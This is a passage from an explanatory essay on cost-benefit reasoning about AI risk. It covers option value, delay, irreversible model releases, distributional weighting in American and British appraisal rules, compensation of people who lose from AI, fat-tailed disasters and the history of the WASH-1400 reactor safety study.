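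So option value can go into the sum, but finding it takes as much work as solving the whole problem. As the OECD chapter points out, anyone who has already compared building now with waiting and learning knows the best decision and has no more use for a separate figure. To make that comparison, the analyst needs to know

- how likely each case is and how much is at stake
- how long it will take for useful evidence to arrive
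- how reliable the evidence will be
- whether anyone will act on it
- what people lose in the meantime.

The evidence might miss a harmful project, or the planner might see the harm and build anyway. Waiting beats building at once only if the chance that someone both discovers the harm and stops the project is above one in five. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. Waiting for a test that detected every harmful project but also led the planner to abandon 44 percent of the sound ones would be no better than building at once.

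Economists have rarely measured option values, and their findings vary widely. The OECD chapter describes two examples, though neither is much of a guide to AI. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to price the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people valued the chance to decide a year later, with more information, at over 75 percent of what they would pay on average for cleaner water.

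### What delay costs

If no one learns anything by waiting, building is the better choice, by 50 to 40. People who want to slow AI development therefore have to say what they expect to learn during the delay, or what safety work they expect to finish.

The deaths that a delay allows are permanent too. The example can account for them, because the lives an early launch would save are part of the first-period earnings. If those earnings are above 50, the planner should build at once and accept the risk.

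The OECD chapter finds the same difficulty in climate policy. Governments that cut emissions early commit money they can't get back, while governments that wait for better science commit the world to more warming. So irreversibility alone doesn't show whether to act or wait. The size of each loss does matter. Society can still build and enjoy every later period after a needless delay, though the people who died in the meantime can't. A permanent disaster takes away those later periods as well.

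How long a delay can be worthwhile depends on the size of the risk. If we again assume that superintelligence would prevent every death, and count only people now living, it would be worth waiting up to about seven weeks at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and up to about 13 years at a risk of 10 percent, to learn for certain whether the system would kill everyone. The dispute over timing is probably mostly about which of these risks is closer to the truth and whether any delay could reveal so much.

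### What people learn only by using a technology

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not development goes ahead. In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman objected that sometimes only development produces it. Fisher and Hanemann accept this for some cases, such as oil off California, where a company drills test wells to find out how much there is. They think it is less common when the uncertainty concerns environmental harm. For example, biologists can test a forest's plants for medicinal uses without anyone felling the forest.

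If the planner can learn about the project only by using it, there is no case for waiting, but there is a case for going slowly. In the example, the planner could build a tenth of the project and learn from it. The tenth yields 1 at first. If the project is sound, the planner builds the rest and gains 100. If it is harmful, the tenth stays in place and causes a loss of 50. The expected net benefit is 1 + 90 − 5 = 86, far better than the 50 from building everything at once. If the planner can also dismantle the tenth in time, the expected net benefit is 91, slightly better than waiting even if the planner would learn just as much by waiting. But some harms appear only at full scale. In that case the planner learns nothing from the trial, and building the rest afterwards gives an expected net benefit of only 41.

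According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in Economic Policy, the economist Joshua Gans thinks that some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess without releasing AI into real markets, so slowing down makes little sense. He qualifies this for releases that can't be reversed, because people then can't act on what they learn.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) recommends a cap on how much a company can scale up a technology in each period, which regulators adjust as evidence arrives from use and from the passage of time. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. In their model, the company takes more risk than society would like, because it gains more from success or bears less of the harm. If such a company goes slower than the cap, it has probably seen bad news that the regulator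 hasn't, and its caution helps everyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows, and that it is the only such rule the regulator would have no reason to drop halfway. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experiments.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof covers one company and a regulator who can enforce the cap, so it leaves out competition from rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for abandoning its own limit. They also judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The lessons are real, but the lack of harm is weak evidence that not pausing was the right decision. In the build-or-wait example,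 the project is sound nine times out of ten, so a planner who builds at once will usually seem to have been right, even though waiting was the better plan.

### Forty years or sixty

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the 1974 idea to AI. In its model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In the paper's illustration, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Every sector using the technology then would suffer damage worth one to five times its output, and half of those sectors would be unable to switch back.

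Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that there won't be one. On these figures, the estimated chance of a disaster falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 such years and about 3 percent after 40. The best plan is to adopt AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in the others at an accelerating pace. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and AI by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

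Faster improvement in AI can justify slower adoption, though people usually expect the opposite. If AI improves by 3.8 percent a year, adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage. At their discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year is worth about 71 today if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. The benefits grow too, but a sector that adopts AI a few years late still gets most of them. When the damage is small compared with output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

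The difference between 40 and 60 years is fragile because it arises from a growth rate close to the discount rate. If growth exceeds the discount rate, the calculation breaks down. Growth in Growiec and Prettner's good scenario is far above 4 percent, so the model can't cover it.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use AI. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but this assumption favours waiting. They also assume that using AI doesn't make a disaster more likely, which favours adoption. They acknowledge that both assumptions could fail and suggest that trying AI in a few sectors might be worthwhile as a way to learn.

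Their conclusions about regulation are less sensitive to the exact numbers. Companies adopt too quickly if they pay for only part of the damage, and they may start in the wrong sectors. Disinformation on social media, for example, could be a disaster for democracy and still be profitable for the platforms. A sector-specific tax would correct this but would require detailed knowledge of the harms. A simpler rule would let low-risk sectors adopt freely and bar the most dangerous ones from adopting until a set date.

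### Releases that nobody can recall

AI companies face a version of the build-or-wait choice when they decide whether to publish a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards after users discover a problem. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a fix.

Running the model privately before publishing it therefore works like the tenth-scale trial. Waiting gives up some benefits, since outside researchers can't study the weights and users have to depend on the company. But if the private release goes well, the company can still publish. Keeping that option matters most for a model well ahead of anything already public. If equally capable weights are already on the internet, holding back preserves few options.

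Releasing a model while keeping its weights private is only partly reversible, because thieves can steal the weights and people can come to rely on the service. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

Several writers on AI risk sort harms by whether people could recover from them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophes, which might affect a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, from existential disasters, which allow no recovery. They argue that existential disasters call for prevention because nobody could learn from one and do better next time.

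Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They argue that evidence for a severe disaster is not evidence for a permanent one, since people might stop the damage, adapt or rebuild. They say an argument for a permanent outcome has to explain why all three responses would fail.

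The build-or-wait framework does not easily fit a gradual loss of human influence. Societies might hand decisions to AI one at a time until they could no longer take them back. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the planner knows which step is irreversible and can pause before it. With gradual delegation, every step might look reversible when people take it, and nobody would know when to stop and wait for evidence.

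### Whether later correction can replace prevention

Banks hold capital in reserve because money that arrives later can make up for an earlier loss. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, argue that no reserve can do this for irreversible harm caused by AI agents, and that only prevention works. AI agents are systems that act by themselves, for example by moving money or editing records.

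One method adapts the formula that banks use for bad loans. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times how far its effects reach. Severity falls by the share of the damage that people can detect and repair. In a hypothetical case, an agent has a 1 percent chance per year of a mistake that does 1,000 units of damage, so its expected harm is 10. If the mistake is a payment to the wrong account and staff can recover 90 percent of the money, the expected harm falls to 1. If the mistake puts patients' medical records on the internet, staff can recover nothing, so the expected harm stays at 10 however much the company spends on monitoring, and only making the mistake less likely would lower it.

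Nagaraj and Lee prove that if a company has to keep the worst irreversible harms below a limit, no amount of spending on detection and repair is enough. They add that prevention can last longer, because removing a dangerous ability from an agent also protects against future attackers, while a detection system has to keep improving as attackers do.

The proof assumes that reviewers can't intercept the irreversible action. If a person has to approve every outgoing file, review clearly does stop some leaks. Nagaraj and Lee could count that approval as prevention, but then the theorem is nearly true by definition. It is still a useful reminder that a check protects against irreversible harm only if it comes before the action. A company that lists its monitoring as a safeguard should therefore say whether anyone could act on an alarm in time. The theorem doesn't show how much prevention is worth,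 however. Denying an agent access to medical records prevents it from leaking them, but also from helping doctors use them.

### Evidence that would decide between waiting and use

According to Fisher and Hanemann, the choice depends on whether people can get the information only by developing the project and, if so, how much development it takes. Researchers could begin to answer both factual questions for AI by recording, for each known harm or dangerous ability, who discovered it, how long after the model was finished, and how many people were using the model by then.

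If testers found most of the serious problems before release, and longer tests found problems that shorter ones had missed, that would be good evidence that developers can learn about a model's problems by delaying its release. If most problems came to light only after millions of people had used a model, and testers could not reproduce them in advance, developers would learn more by releasing it. Problems that showed up among the first few thousand users would favour small, reversible releases.

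How much researchers can learn about a harm before AI is released probably differs from harm to harm. As Gans says, economists can hardly measure job losses before companies adopt AI. Researchers can test whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon without releasing it, by running a controlled trial with volunteers. Even there, they have learned less from waiting than one might hope, since a large trial still left Anthropic without compelling evidence that the risk was high.

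No one can learn from extinction after it happens, so the evidence has to come from smaller failures. Researchers could check whether the failures they found in older models predicted failures in later ones. If they did, pausing to study current models would help make the next ones safe. If each generation fails in new ways, pausing before building the next one would teach little, and Bostrom would be right that the time to stop is after the new system exists and before its full release.

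## Harms that fall on people who do not share the gains

Some harms are known from the start. In the Lopsided project, everyone knows that 10 of the 1,000 people will end up worse off, and the benefit-to-harm ratio is still 10:1. Economists have understood this for decades, and many defend leaving the losers' identity out of the total, for better reasons than critics usually acknowledge.

### Winners who could pay

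In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no scientific method could compare one person's gain with another's loss. Almost every policy hurts someone, so this seemed to leave economists with little to recommend. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 using the example of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. Kaldor argued that the government could have taxed the people who gained, compensated the landlords in full and still left the gainers better off. Whether it should do so was, in his view, a political question. John Hicks developed the idea the same year, and economists now call it the Kaldor-Hicks test. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they ever do.

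The Lopsided project passes easily. If each of the 990 winners paid 0.1 into a fund, the fund would hold 99. Each of the 10 losers, who are 9 worse off, could then receive 9.9, and all 1,000 people would end up 0.9 better off, exactly as in the Repairable project. If nobody sets up the fund, the 10 losers stay 9 worse off. The ratio is 10:1 with or without the fund, because payments between people don't change the total.

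Hicks later offered a reason not to insist on compensating the losers every time. Suppose a country carries out 100 Lopsided projects and chance picks a new set of 10 losers for each. The average person gains 100 and loses 10. Someone would end up worse off only by being among the losers at least 11 times, and the chance of that is below 1 in 100 million. But if the same 10 people lose every time, each of them ends up 900 worse off. So the case for ignoring who loses rests partly on the factual claim that losses from different policies fall on different people.

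The test also depends on how the analyst measures a loss. Compensation means the sum a loser would accept, but analysts usually record what the loser would pay to avoid the harm, which can't exceed what the person has. A retired couple with $30,000 in savings whose home is on the site of a planned data centre might refuse to leave for less than $200,000, yet could pay at most $30,000 to stay. If the site is worth $100,000 to the developer, the project passes when the loss is recorded as $30,000 and fails when it is recorded as $200,000.

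### Weighting by income

A distributional weight is a multiplier that counts a dollar gained or lost by a poorer person for more than one gained or lost by a richer person. The usual formula is

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^power

The reference income is normally the national median. The power describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At a power of 1, a 1 percent rise in income is worth the same to everyone, and higher powers give more weight to the poor.

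In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4 to weight gains and losses by median income divided by the person's income, raised to the power 1.4. A person on half the median income then has a weight of 2^1.4, or 2.64, so a loss of $100 counts as $264. For someone on twice the median, the weight is 0.38.

The table applies several powers to the Lopsided project, on the assumption that everyone except the 10 losers has the median income.

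| Power | Weight at half the median | Ratio | Weight at a quarter of the median | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5:1 | 4 | 2.5:1 |
| 1.3 (Britain, 2026) | 2.46 | 4.1:1 | 6.06 | 1.6:1 |
| 1.4 (United States, 2023) | 2.64 | 3.8:1 | 6.96 | 1.4:1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5:1 | 16 | 0.6:1 |

These ratios weight only the harm. The 10 losers also get a share of the benefits, and weighting that share as well raises the American figures slightly, to 3.9:1 and 1.5:1. At a power of 1.4, the project fails only if the losers live on less than about 18 percent of the median income.

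The weights change the ratio more when the gains go to rich people. If the whole benefit of 1,000 went to people on four times the median, it would count as 144. A harm of 100 to people on half the median would count as 264, so the ratio would fall from 10:1 to about 0.5:1.

Distributional weights change how analysts treat transfers, which cancel out in an ordinary total. Equitable Growth (2023), a Washington research group, gives the example of a 2019 proposal to restrict food aid. The official analysis counted billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from the recipients to the government. AI software that lets employers cut 900 from their wage bills also transfers money, in this case from workers to employers. If the employers gain 1,800 in total and the workers lose 900, the unweighted net benefit is 900. But if the workers earn half the median income, their weighted loss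 is 2,375, and the net result is a loss of 575. This assumes that the employers' owners earn the median income. If they earn more, the net loss is larger.

American agencies had little time to try any of this. The weights were optional, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had complained that the 2023 draft made even basic analysis of who gains and loses optional, while still emphasising net benefits (UCSF PRHE's *OMB’s draft Circular A-4 falls short on equity* (2023)). According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the final version kept the recommendations on weighting. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 circular (the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025)). The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposed the change, confirms that the 2003 version is back.

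The 2003 circular calls for agencies to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups, so that officials can consider this alongside the total, but it includes no distributional weights. An American agency assessing an AI rule today would therefore report an unweighted net benefit and, if it judged the matter important, a description of who bears the costs.

### Two British reviews of the same habit

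In Britain, critics said that the government's appraisal method steered investment away from poorer regions, and the Treasury reviewed it twice.

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2020* found no bias in the core method, but it found problems in how people used it. Many proposals lacked a clear objective, so the choice between options became "heavily reliant" on a benefit-cost ratio. This gave proposers a reason to pad the ratio with unlikely benefits. Local councils often lacked the staff to do the work and hired consultants, who might simply be asked to produce a high figure. The Treasury listed "ignoring the question of who the benefits go to and who bears the costs" among the failings of a single ratio. It told officials to calculate ratios only for options that already had a strong case for meeting their objectives, and to examine how proposals affected different places.

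Five years later, under a new government, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found much the same habit. Local officials complained that cut-offs such as 1.0 or 2.0 turned the ratio into a target. The review again found no conclusive evidence that the method favoured London and the south-east, but so few business cases were public that the Treasury admitted it would struggle to prove the absence of bias. Many of the people it consulted also asked how to apply distributional weights.

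HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) gives a formula for distributional weights, with an exponent of 1.3, and requires officials to print weighted results beside unweighted ones. If the distributional effects are small, officials need only describe them. If the effects are very large, or if redistribution is the aim, officials must estimate the effect on each group's welfare. New summary tables set out the costs, benefits and risks of each option so that ministers don't rely on one headline number.

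In June 2026 the Treasury reported that this new approach would shape decisions such as the one on Northern Powerhouse Rail, a railway scheme for the north of England. It is too early to call the problem solved, since the 2020 reforms also looked adequate on paper. The British experience suggests that adding a weight to the formula is the easy part, because ministers and officials in a hurry still want one number, and people who need their approval will try to improve that number.

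### Redistribution through taxes

Many economists would drop distributional weights and leave fairness to the tax system. In the best-known version of this argument, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that a rule that shifts money from high earners to low earners weakens the incentive to earn more, just as an income tax does. But the rule also causes waste, because officials pick a worse project or safety standard to shift the money. Taxes could move the same money without that extra waste.

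The Office of Management and Budget's 2023 weights count each dollar of benefit to a household on half the median income as $2.64, so officials could justify spending up to $264,000 on a flood wall that protects $100,000 of such a household's property. The household would surely prefer $200,000 in cash, which would also save taxpayers $64,000. *Why Office of Management and Budget’s (OMB) Social Welfare Function* makes this kind of objection to using the weights for property losses, and adds one about risks to life.

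Suppose that, for the same small cut in the risk of death, someone on half the median income would pay two thirds as much as someone on the median income, and someone on twice the median would pay 1.5 times as much. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million at the median, the poorer person's life counts as about $6.7 million and the richer person's as about $15 million. Distributional weights change these figures to about $18 million and $6 million, so officials would spend three times as much to protect the poorer person as the richer one. Analysts can value everyone's life equally by assuming that the weights exactly cancel the difference in willingness to pay, but the article disputes that assumption.

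The argument for taxes compares the weighted project with a cash payment that someone actually makes. If no one will make that payment, the choice is between the Lopsided project without compensation and no project. The record of compensation is poor. When imports from China grew after the 1990s, American factory towns lost jobs while consumers across the country got cheaper goods. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that extra government transfers replaced only a small part of the earnings lost in the hardest-hit areas, although the United States had long had a programme for workers displaced by trade.

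Income taxes are also a poorly targeted way to help people who lose from a particular technology. A translator whose rates have halved because of AI pays the same tax as anyone else on the same income. A call-centre worker in Manila can't receive an American tax credit, even if the company that gains is American.

Some critics object that the choice of weights is political, and it does affect the result. In the table, moving from a power of 1 to a power of 2 can turn a ratio of 2.5:1 into 0.6:1 on identical facts. But an analyst who leaves weights out has also made a choice. That analyst has used a power of zero, which values a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it and so gives more influence to people who can pay more. The British practice of printing both totals is sensible because readers can see whether the decision depends on the weight. Where it does, a minister should have to defend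 the choice of weight in public.

Weighting harms by income also requires data that agencies may not have. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, discuss the modelling and data problems that the 2023 guidance raised. To weight the harms of an AI product, an analyst would need to know the incomes of the people it harms, but a company that releases a general-purpose model may not even know who those people are.

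### What income weights miss

If the 10 losers in the Lopsided project earn the median income, their weight is 1 and the ratio goes back to 10:1, even though the project still takes 10 from each of them for other people's benefit.

Income weights can make an assessment worse when the people harmed are well paid. Suppose a lawyer earning twice the median income loses so much work to AI that their income falls to half the median, a loss of 1.5 median incomes. With an exponent of 1.4, weighting the loss by the old income gives 0.57, and weighting it by the new income gives 3.96. Both figures are wrong because a single weight is accurate only for small changes in income. Adding up the loss dollar by dollar, with the weight rising as the lawyer gets poorer, gives 1.4, which is close to the unweighted loss. Using the old income, which seems the natural choice, would therefore miss more than half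 of the harm.

Consent matters separately from income, as Starr's and Fischhoff's work on voluntary risks suggested. It is also central to Governor Ron DeSantis's reply to Altman. DeSantis rejected the idea that technology executives should determine how much harm from AI society tolerates, International Business Times reported. Turner (2026) contrasts the governor's concerns with the stance of President Trump, a fellow Republican, in *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman*, so the dispute doesn't simply follow party lines.

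Compensation alone would not answer DeSantis, because even if OpenAI repaid every victim in full, its executives would still have decided how many victims there would be. In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules from liability rules. Under a property rule, nobody may take what is yours unless you agree to a price. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without your agreement but has to pay a price that a court or official sets. The Kaldor-Hicks test is weaker than both because it requires neither agreement nor payment.

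Requiring consent for every risk (a property rule) would forbid driving, so societies instead require compensation for most accidents (a liability rule) and keep property rules for things like bodily integrity. Defenders of distributional weights can fairly reply that nobody offered them as a complete theory of justice. Weights can correct how an assessment values lost income, while risk limits and ordinary law protect rights. A weighted total becomes misleading when an assessor presents it as if it had already dealt with fairness.

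People not yet born can't agree to anything or collect a payment. One justification for discounting future losses is that money invested today could grow enough to compensate the people who bear them. At Britain's rate of 3.5 percent a year, a loss of £100 in 30 years counts as about £36 today, because £36 invested at that rate would grow to £100. The economists Ben Groom and Mark Freeman have recommended that the Treasury cut the rate to 3 percent, which would raise the figure to £41. At either rate, the reasoning holds only if somebody sets the money aside, and appraisers don't check whether anyone has. A fund would not help with a permanent loss such as extinction.

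### Who gains and who loses from AI

Workers harmed by AI were hard to find in national job figures in early 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) cited a February study of 6,000 executives, the vast majority of whom saw little effect of AI on their operations, although about two thirds used it. Some technology companies, including Block and Snap, had begun mass layoffs because of AI automation. Yet employers nationwide added 178,000 jobs in March, and unemployment fell slightly to 4.3 percent.

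National figures can miss some losses. If firms hired fewer graduates as analysts and those who missed out took jobs in shops, the unemployment rate would barely move. The graduates working in shops would earn less than they might have, although no employer had dismissed them.

AI experts are much more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally. In a Pew Research Center comparison of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults, published in 2025, 76 percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them and 15 percent expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24 percent expected benefit and 43 percent expected harm. Sam Altman has said that the industry has not done a good job of explaining AI's benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’*. Better explanation would help if the public has misjudged its own interests.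 But experts who build and sell AI probably gain more from it than a typical worker does. If so, both groups could be right, and better explanation would not close the gap.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists on who is most vulnerable to each of 24 risks and who is most responsible for dealing with it. The specialists named AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, but the developers of general-purpose AI, governments and other rule-makers as the most responsible. They also ranked the concentration of power among the five most severe risks, and one of them remarked that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

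The MIT researchers point out that aviation and medicines have the same split, which mandatory standards, liability and enforcement help to address. They judge that such mechanisms are new or missing for AI. The finding is about exposure to harm, so it doesn't show that the public loses overall. Someone can be highly vulnerable to AI scams and still gain more from AI than they lose to scams.

### Whether anyone pays the losers

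Politicians and executives have begun to discuss compensation, or something like it. In June 2026 Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders to talk about public ownership in AI companies (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). According to Fortune (2026), officials had also held early talks with AI executives about companies voluntarily giving the government shares, whose returns might pay a dividend to every American household. Sanders's bill would go further and let the federal government block company decisions that could harm Americans. Of these ideas, only the power to block decisions comes close to meeting DeSantis's objection.

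An equal dividend compensates people poorly when losses are concentrated. If the government collected 90 from the Lopsided project, the 10 losers' combined net loss, and shared it among all 1,000 people, everyone would get 0.09 and the losers would still be about 8.9 worse off. Fully compensating them through equal payments would mean giving everyone 9, or 9,000 in all, which is nine times the project's entire benefit. A dividend makes more sense if losses are widespread or if nobody can identify the losers. If firms hired fewer graduates, for example, a graduate couldn't prove that a particular firm would have offered them a job in a world without AI.

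Unemployment insurance, the main American programme for people who lose work, depends on past earnings. Workers who lose their jobs can generally claim it, but graduates who have never been hired can't. If AI mainly reduces hiring rather than causing layoffs, the programme will not cover most of the people affected.

Researchers could use individual tax records to check whether people who lose from AI are compensated. They would follow people who trained for occupations that AI can largely do, and who entered the job market just before or just after it could do them, and compare them with people of the same ages in occupations it hardly affects. The comparison would need to cover perhaps ten years of income after taxes and benefits, including any AI dividend, and adjust for goods and services that AI has made cheaper. If the exposed group fell behind and then caught up, its members would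 have been compensated, whether through new jobs, lower prices or government support. If the group stayed behind while company profits and other people's incomes rose, the people who gained could have compensated them but did not.

The records should also show whether the same people lose repeatedly. Hicks's defence of uncompensated losses would gain support if the workers who missed out on jobs were no more likely than others to fall for AI scams or to pay higher electricity bills near data centres, but it would fail if those losses were concentrated in the same households. Hacks and scams are easier to study than missing jobs because the victims know they were harmed. Regulators could start by publishing the share of hack and scam losses that victims recover each year from companies and insurers or through the courts.

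## Rare disasters that dominate the average

Insurers and compensation funds need to know roughly how much they will pay out in an average year. Anyone who calculates a benefit-to-harm ratio needs the same kind of figure, because expected harm is an average. A few years of records are enough to estimate it for car crashes, but for some other harms the average depends mostly on disasters so rare that the records may not contain one.

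Men's heights have a thin tail. The average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall, 95 percent are within 6 inches of that, and nobody has ever reached 9 feet. Share prices, by contrast, have a fat tail, meaning extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. Phillips-Robins (2022) points out in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that the biggest monthly rise in the main American share index between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 percent. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the biggest rise would have been about 16 percent.

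### A small change in the exponent

The simplest fat tail to work with is a power law. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x is x⁻ᵃ, for any x above 1. The higher the exponent a, the rarer large losses are. If a is 1, one loss in 100 exceeds 100 and one in 1,000 exceeds 1,000. If a is above 1, the mean loss is a/(a − 1).

Suppose an AI product has expected benefits of 30 and causes one loss of this kind.

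| Exponent a | Median loss | Chance of a loss above 1,000 | Mean loss | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 1 in 32,000 | 3 | 10:1 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 1 in 2,000 | 11 | 2.7:1 |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 1 in 1,400 | 21 | 1.4:1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 in 1,000 | infinite | none |

The median loss barely changes between the rows, so someone who watched the product for a while would notice little difference. With an exponent of 1.1, half of the mean comes from the one loss in 2,000 that exceeds about 1,000. With an exponent of 1, every tenfold range of losses (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) adds the same amount to the mean, so the mean is infinite and there is no ratio to report.

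Averaging past losses usually underestimates the true mean. At an exponent of 1.1, 100 recorded losses typically average about 5, less than half the true mean of 11, so the ratio appears to be 6:1 when it is 2.7:1. Taleb (2018) calculates in *How Much Data Do You Need?* that at an exponent of about 1.14, an average needs over a billion times more observations to be as stable as one from a bell curve.

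Statisticians do better by estimating the exponent. With the Hill estimator, a standard method, the analyst in this example takes the natural logarithm of every loss, averages the logarithms and divides 1 by the result. An average of 0.91 gives an exponent of 1.1, and an average of 0.95 gives 1.05. But with 100 losses and a true exponent of 1.1, the estimate can easily fall anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3, so the analyst might report a ratio of 7:1 or conclude that no ratio exists.

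Analysts need about 1,700 losses to tell an exponent of 1.05 from an exponent of 1, even if every loss follows the power law exactly. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024), they usually apply the method only to the largest 1 to 5 percent of losses in real data. They would therefore need at least 34,000 records to get 1,700 usable losses.

Chen and Wang collect similarly low exponents for real losses, with estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes, about 0.7 for some wind damage, and 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber attacks. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be certain a real set of losses has an infinite mean, though infinite-mean models fit these data better than the alternatives. Benefits can have the same problem, since Chen and Wang also cite an exponent below 1 for the financial returns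 from some technological innovations. An AI enthusiast could therefore argue that past benefits understate the average just as badly as past harms do.

### What a clean record can rule out

The Ruinous project has the same problem, even though it involves no power law. Its 10:1 ratio depends on a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The ratio falls to 1:1 if the chance is really 1 in 100, and rises to 100:1 if it is 1 in 10,000.

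Suppose a company has launched 100 such projects without a disaster. The probability of that record is 99 percent if each project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, 90 percent if the chance is 1 in 1,000, and still 37 percent if it is 1 in 100. The company would need about 300 launches without a disaster to make a 1 in 100 chance look unlikely, and about 3,000 to do the same for 1 in 1,000. If the disaster is extinction, no one would be left to record it, so any existing record will show none.

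When records are this thin, analysts can try to calculate the probability of a disaster by estimating how often each component fails and working out which combinations of failures would cause one. Nuclear engineers made the most ambitious attempt to do this.

### The reactor and the meteor

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study in 1957 of the worst accident a civilian reactor could have. The study described alarming consequences but gave no realistic probability. Some experts had refused to estimate one because a number would encourage the belief that anyone could know it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016) describes what followed. An update in 1965 found that bigger reactors would have even worse accidents. The commission hired a contractor to estimate the probability, and the contractor put it between 1 in 100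 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The commission rightly distrusted this estimate and never published the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, officials refused but promised a new study.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new study, known by its document number, WASH-1400. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. They worked in four steps.

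1. Start with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and draw a branching diagram of what happens if each safety system works or fails. Engineers call this an event tree.
2. For each safety system, work backwards from its failure to the broken valves, operator errors and maintenance mistakes that could cause it. This diagram is a fault tree.
3. Use failure rates for the parts to calculate the probability of each path through the event tree, and estimate how much radioactivity would escape.
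4. Combine the possible releases with different weather and nearby populations, which produced 140,000 cases.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the chance of a core melting was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and that the most likely meltdown would kill nobody outside the plant. With 100 reactors running, the estimated yearly chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people was 1 in a million. According to its executive summary, a meteor was equally likely to kill 1,000 people in an American population centre, and other kinds of accident and natural disaster were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people.

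The charts in the summary counted only people who died soon after an accident. The summary mentioned separately that a severe accident could also cause about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. Notes under the charts put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of 5 either way. The summary left it to "a broader segment of society" to decide what risk was acceptable, but the NRC's press release announced that the risk was very low compared with other risks.

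Critics objected to both the calculations and the tone. After Congressman Morris Udall complained that the summary was misleading, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis for a year-long review. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure the error bounds were "greatly understated", but could not say by how much (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

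Part of the reason was a lack of data and common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. If two pumps each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both fail together 1 time in 10,000, but if the same technician services both badly, the chance that both fail could be close to 1 in 100. The reviewers also doubted that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed. However, the study did not account for operators improvising their way out of trouble, which would make it overstate the risk. Lewis and colleagues could not tell which errors were larger. They still called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, although one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

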